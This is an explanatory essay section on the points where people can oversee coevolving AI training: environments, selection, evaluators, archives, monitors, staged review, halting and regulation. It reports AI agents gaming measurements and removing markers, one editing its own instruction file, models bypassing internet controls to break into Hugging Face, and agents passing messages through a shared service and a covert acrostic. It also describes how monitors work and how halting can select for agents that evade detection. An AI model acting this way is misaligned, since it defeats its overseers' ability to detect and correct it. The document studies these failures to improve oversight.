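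## Where people can intervene in a coevolving system

Byrnes has asked Silver to publish the reward, but that would open only one part of the training loop to correction. People can also change the environment, decide which agents meet and which get copied, inspect the results, and stop the run.

Most of these measures work indirectly. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) compares the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who sets the incentives and leaves others to make the products. It distinguishes the ideal objective, which is what the designer hopes for, including that nobody gets hurt; the explicit incentives, which are what the system selects for, such as survival and copying; and the agent incentives, which are what the agents themselves come to pursue. Krcah's toppling creatures came from a gap between the ideal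 objective and the explicit incentives, because his height score did not capture jumping. People's taste for sugar comes from a gap between the explicit incentives and the agent incentives.

### Control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether people can constrain an open-ended system without losing the creativity that made it worth building. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency assigns projects and restricts what scientists tell each other. The centrally managed society would probably progress much more slowly, but the open one might also publish better ways to build a weapon. Ecoffet and colleagues don't know how best to balance control and creativity, and they offer few confident recommendations.

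They also give a reason to be wary of complete control. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people used their reason to question their own desires and to pursue justice, love and art. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth came from departing from evolution's incentive, and a designer who held agents strictly to their incentives might prevent them from developing similar values. If some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, capable agents might even discover them by reasoning. But this is a weak case for leaving agents alone. Departing from evolution's incentive also led people to drug addiction, and a designer who relies on agents to outgrow their incentives has no control over the values they develop instead.

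Experiments can partly answer how much control people have through the environment. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a fixed time, then copying its state into several runs with different random seeds. If all the runs produce similar agents, changing the environment is a fairly dependable way to change the outcome. It may not be dependable, since in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations the same rules produced prey that feared predators in some runs and prey that were attracted to them in others.

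Payoffs strongly affect what agents do with their skills, as the hide-and-seek variants showed. But simplifying the environment to make it more predictable can limit what agents learn. With fixed starting positions and no walls, the hide-and-seek agents learned only two of their six strategies.

### Rewards for following instructions

In 2020 Richard Ngo proposed several ways to change training environments so that agents develop safer motives. He expected that rewarding agents for each other's success would be the easiest way to get cooperation. But agents trained this way might still come to want resources as an end in themselves, because resources are useful for almost any task, including helping others. He therefore looked for training that would make an agent care only about fulfilling another agent's goals.

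His main idea was to separate planning from work:

1. A planner receives detailed instructions, in ordinary language, for a task too complicated to do alone.
2. A worker gets the same reward as the planner but can't see the instructions. The planner can send it only short commands and feedback.
3. The instructions and the planner's reward change partway through, so the worker has to keep listening.
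4. The pair practises on a very wide range of tasks, and each worker serves many planners, so it can't just learn the habits of one.

A worker that liked to hoard would still do well on tasks where hoarding helps. Ngo hoped that, for every such motive, the range of tasks would include one where acting on it scored worse than obeying.

The worker's incentive to obey the planner depends on what the worker knows. Suppose the planner's command is the best move 80 percent of the time. A worker whose own judgement is right 70 percent of the time does better by obeying, but once its judgement is right 90 percent of the time, it does better by ignoring the planner. Ngo suggested hiding most of the environment from the worker, so that the planner always knows something the worker needs. This keeps obedience in the worker's interest but wastes some of its ability.

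He also suggested that agents might listen to others more if most knowledge were easier to learn from other agents than to work out alone, so designers could provide a permanent record that every agent can read and add to. He thought tasks that need large-scale coordination might also teach agents to follow a central planner, and to detect and punish agents that don't.

Ngo worried that none of this would carry over to people. Workers might learn to obey artificial agents like those in their training without being motivated to obey humans, who are very different. He proposed training in many domains, some directly involving people, though he expected human time to be too expensive for more than a small part of the training. He also proposed putting agents in unfamiliar simulations with AIs they had never met, to test whether they would cooperate and follow commands. This would be a good test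 of obedience to unfamiliar AIs, but it would not directly test obedience to humans.

The planner and worker could also stop using English, as Facebook's negotiating bots did. One commenter suggested penalising messages that a language model didn't recognise as English, then pointed out that a planner could still hide a second message in the first letters of the words.

### From competition to safer training

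Ngo's other proposal was to use competition early and then move agents away from it. He ranked four kinds of training, from the safest and most difficult way to reach general intelligence to the easiest and most dangerous:

1. training a language model to answer questions correctly
2. reinforcement learning on limited tasks, such as games
3. reinforcement learning on general tasks in large simulations over long periods
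4. competition among many agents

An agent would start with the fourth, move to the third once it reached a set level of competence, and continue towards the first. Later training would then put less pressure on it to pursue large-scale goals and to deceive or manipulate rivals.

The plan depends on two guesses. The first is that safer training is hard mainly at the start, and works well once an agent is intelligent. An intelligent agent explores better, so it can learn from rarer rewards, and people can make questions almost as hard as they like. Ngo's example was Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before she was two but earned a degree from Radcliffe College in four years. He thought she could learn from so little information because evolution had already prepared her brain.

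The other guess is that the agent doesn't keep dangerous motives from the earlier stages. This is hard to reconcile with Ngo's own prediction that an agent trained to run a company would probably keep its desire for resources and hide it. If reinforcement learning preserves old skills, as the findings by Shenfeld and colleagues on forgetting suggest, the agent should stay intelligent as it moves to safer tasks, but its old motives may survive in the same way.

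Ngo suggested finding the part of the network responsible for pursuing goals and removing it before each move. That would be easy only where motives are stored separately, as the reward lists are in capture the flag. One commenter doubted that answering questions is particularly safe, since writing a good advertising slogan takes some knowledge of human psychology.

Language models are usually trained in the opposite order, first on human text and then with reinforcement learning and sometimes self-play. Competition is therefore the final influence on which human habits survive. The sequence page for *Shaping safer goals* describes all of Ngo's proposals as speculative brainstorming.

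### Breeding and open selection

Ecoffet and colleagues use animals to compare breeding with open ecological selection, where nobody chooses what gets copied. People bred wolves into dogs, and about 30 generations of selection were enough to produce tame foxes. But interventions in whole ecosystems have often gone badly. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did severe damage without solving the intended problem.

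In Price's formula, the fox breeders controlled w, the number of copies an animal leaves. They made w depend on tameness, so tameness increased over the generations. When toads breed in the wild, w depends on food, predators and disease, and nobody can set it. AI developers would lose control of w in the same way if agents could copy themselves or anyone could modify their weights.

Breeding can also fail because the breeder can't see the trait that matters, as in Ofria's first test.

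Having people make the choices also takes a lot of time. One run of the signalling-robot experiment involved 1,000 robots over 500 generations. A person who spent ten seconds judging each robot would need almost 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to do most of the judging. This would make breeding practical, but agents could exploit the model. In some experiments, though, human choices made a search for new behaviour more efficient.

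Even when an automatic score decides which agents survive, people can still control which agents interact. They can keep a hall of fame, a set of past opponents that current agents still have to face. This preserves the pressure from old opponents, though it can weaken the pressure from current ones. People can also make the agents in a group more closely related, which favours sharing.

### Evaluators and human-data anchors

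The best evidence that changing the evaluator helps comes from AIDE², where agents gamed their measurements less after being selected on scores they could not see. Denying agents access to the evaluator also prevents them from removing markers, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Hidden scores can reduce capability because agents get less feedback on what to improve.

Sheth and colleagues suggest an overseer that evolves alongside the agents and specialises in finding unsafe behaviour. Hillis's parasites are a good precedent, but his scoring rule could identify every failure, and no such rule exists for honesty. If the overseer and an agent are rewarded for agreeing, they could also stop challenging each other, as a teacher and a student can.

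Some behaviours are dangerous even to test, because finding out whether a controller will crash a robot normally means running it. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for avoiding such tests, in which a search must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall.

A human-data anchor limits how far agents can move from human behaviour, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. Sheth and colleagues also propose limiting how much each new output may differ from the last. This makes change easier to follow, but an agent allowed to move one unit per round could still be 100 units from its starting point after 100 rounds. A penalty tied to the original human data would grow as the agent moved away. An anchor's effect on capability depends on the task. AlphaStar needed human data to become strong, while AlphaGo Zero did better without it.

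### Reading the lineage

Saved ancestors let people see when an agent changed and restore an earlier version. Researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive to catch the agent that removed the markers. Sheth and colleagues cite the case of OpenClaw, an agent that reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to the file that sets its own behaviour. Nobody noticed for two weeks. A daily comparison with a saved copy of the file would have shown the change the next morning.

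An archive is less useful when it is too large to read. FunSearch, a system that evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. At one minute per iteration, a person would need about eight years of full-time work to read them all. Small early changes can also have large effects later, so researchers may not be able to reproduce a result or find its cause.

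Automatic monitors can read far more than people can. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Monitoring becomes weaker when models can solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Systems that evolve new network designs are also harder to monitor, because many tools for inspecting networks work only on particular designs.

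### Why a safety certificate can fail later

A review can show that a system is acceptable today without showing that it will stay that way. Sheth and colleagues express this with a simple measure of risk. Let h(A) be the harm caused by an output A, such as a plan or a piece of code, and let Mₜ be what a reviewer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

This is the average harm the reviewer expects from A, given what they know. The output is acceptably safe if its risk is no greater than a threshold ε. Now let A₁ be an output the system produces soon after the review and A₂ one it produces later. The certificate fails if

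Rₜ(A₁) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A₂) > ε

Suppose the highest acceptable risk, ε, is 0.01. If the estimated risk is 0.002 for next week's output and 0.05 for next year's, a certificate based on next week's output shouldn't cover next year's.

Both estimates in this formula come from the time of the review, so the reviewer could in principle foresee the later danger. The problem is worse if A₂ also looks safe at time t and its estimated risk rises above ε only when the reviewer learns more. This is a serious possibility in an open-ended system, which by definition keeps producing outputs that are hard for an earlier observer to predict. But unpredictable outputs aren't necessarily harmful, so the formula shows only how a certificate could fail.

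Reviewing more often helps. If each round of evolution has a 0.5 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault in 100 rounds is 39 percent. With a review every ten rounds, the chance of a fault arising between two reviews is about 5 percent, and a reviewer who catches it can return to the last good version. This takes ten reviews instead of one at the end, and it works only if the reviews find the faults.

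Sheth and colleagues argue that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty must reduce the third. Their example is OpenClaw's library of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Fast growth with poor security in one case doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. A more accurate test that uses fewer resources could make a system safer without slowing it down.

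### Review and halting at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is a current example of reviewing models in stages, though it covers OpenAI's most advanced models in general rather than coevolution in particular. A Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), describes the stages in detail.

During research, models train and run in isolated environments with no internet connection, because OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on their alignment alone to prevent harm. A model has to pass a safety review before employees use it for real work, where it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. It has to pass another before public release, and the most capable models also undergo outside testing at that point.

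OpenAI tightened these rules after an incident in July 2026. During a security evaluation, its models got around the controls on internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be separate also used a shared software service as a message board. Designers who control which agents interact therefore have to look for channels they didn't intend to provide.

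The July incident also shows why staged review has to begin before a model leaves simulation. Silver's plan to watch how agents behave in a simulation depends on their staying inside it. Even if they do, the real world will differ from the simulated one. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest rehearsing the move to the real world by training agents in a rough simulation and testing them in a more accurate one. This is cheaper than building physical test sites, but it can't reveal how the real world differs from both simulations.

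OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping runs. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also halts the output if the system itself fails. Researchers don't need to build a stop function into each program.

Those 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before the work stopped, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI had said in August that teams responding to its most urgent alerts should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was one of those, the response was much too slow.

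Halting a run can also select for agents that evade detection. If developers stop whenever they detect misconduct, remove the agents they caught and continue with the rest, the agents that went undetected become the parents of the next generation, much as in Ofria's first test. Developers could avoid some of this problem by changing the payoff that rewarded the misconduct or by restarting from an ancestor that predates it.

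Safety measures have already slowed OpenAI's training. The company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks in the summer, and reported that new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's long-term aim is for this documentation to become a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation.

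### Whether the law reaches training

The EU AI Act mostly doesn't cover systems still in training. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets this exclusion as covering pretraining and later training until the first deployment, whether inside or outside the company. A developer could therefore run contests between agents for months without the Act regulating the contests themselves.

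Under the EU AI Act, some duties begin during development. A company has to notify the regulator if it expects a general-purpose model to exceed the Act's threshold for training compute, and it has to document how it trained and tested the model. The European Commission says that risk management for models with systemic risk, the Act's most demanding category, includes considering their autonomy and use as agents.

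*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which involves human participants and needs prior approval. Recital 25, available in the AI Act Explorer, exempts systems made solely for scientific research but not other systems that researchers use. These limits matter when real customers decide which agents persist. Sales agents that compete for real clients are probably on the market or in a real-world test, even though selection is still changing them, while those that compete for simulated clients are still in development.

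California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also covers advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both this law and the European one, applies its risk process to models released outside the company. It covers internally used models only in some cases, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards should also address risky internal uses of advanced models.

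*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers give an auditor a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model, then wait at least ten days, perhaps rising to 90, before using that version for anything except safety tests. They could keep training it in the meantime. The post rejects delaying training, partly because that would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Coevolution makes the rule harder to apply because it is unclear whether using a saved version as an opponent for its successor would count as internal use.

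Company rules can cover more of the training process than the law does, although a company can rewrite its own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

### Points of intervention

| Where people can act | What they can change | Supporting result | How it can fail | Cost to capability |
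|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and payoffs | Which skills and motives help an agent | Hide-and-seek agents used walls differently under different rewards | The same rules can produce opposite values; obedience to agents may not extend to people | Simpler environments teach fewer skills |
| Order of training | How long competition shapes an agent | No direct test; reinforcement learning can preserve old skills | Competitive motives may survive too | Safer training may be slower |
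| Who meets and who gets copied | Whether helping others pays | Robots signalled honestly when whole colonies were selected | Hidden channels, uncontrolled copying, traits the breeder can't see | Human choices are slow; old opponents can weaken pressure from current ones |
| Evaluator | Which behaviour earns fitness | Agents in AIDE² gamed measurements less after selection on hidden scores | Agents exploit whatever the evaluator misses | Less feedback for agents |
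| Human-data anchor | Distance from human behaviour | Diplodocus worked well with people | High rewards outweigh it; it preserves human vices | Helped in StarCraft, may limit play in Go |
| Lineages, ancestors and reasoning | Whether people can find and undo a change | The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive exposed an agent that removed markers | Too much to read; reasoning may stay unwritten | About 20 percent extra computing for OpenAI's monitoring |
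| Review before leaving simulation | Which agents gain access to people and real systems | Ofria's organisms behaved differently outside their test | Agents keep changing, or behave differently in the real world | Delays, and repeated reviews |
| Power to stop | How long harmful activity continues | OpenAI can halt output within 35 seconds of a decision | Slow decisions, copies elsewhere, selection for evading detection | Lost training time |
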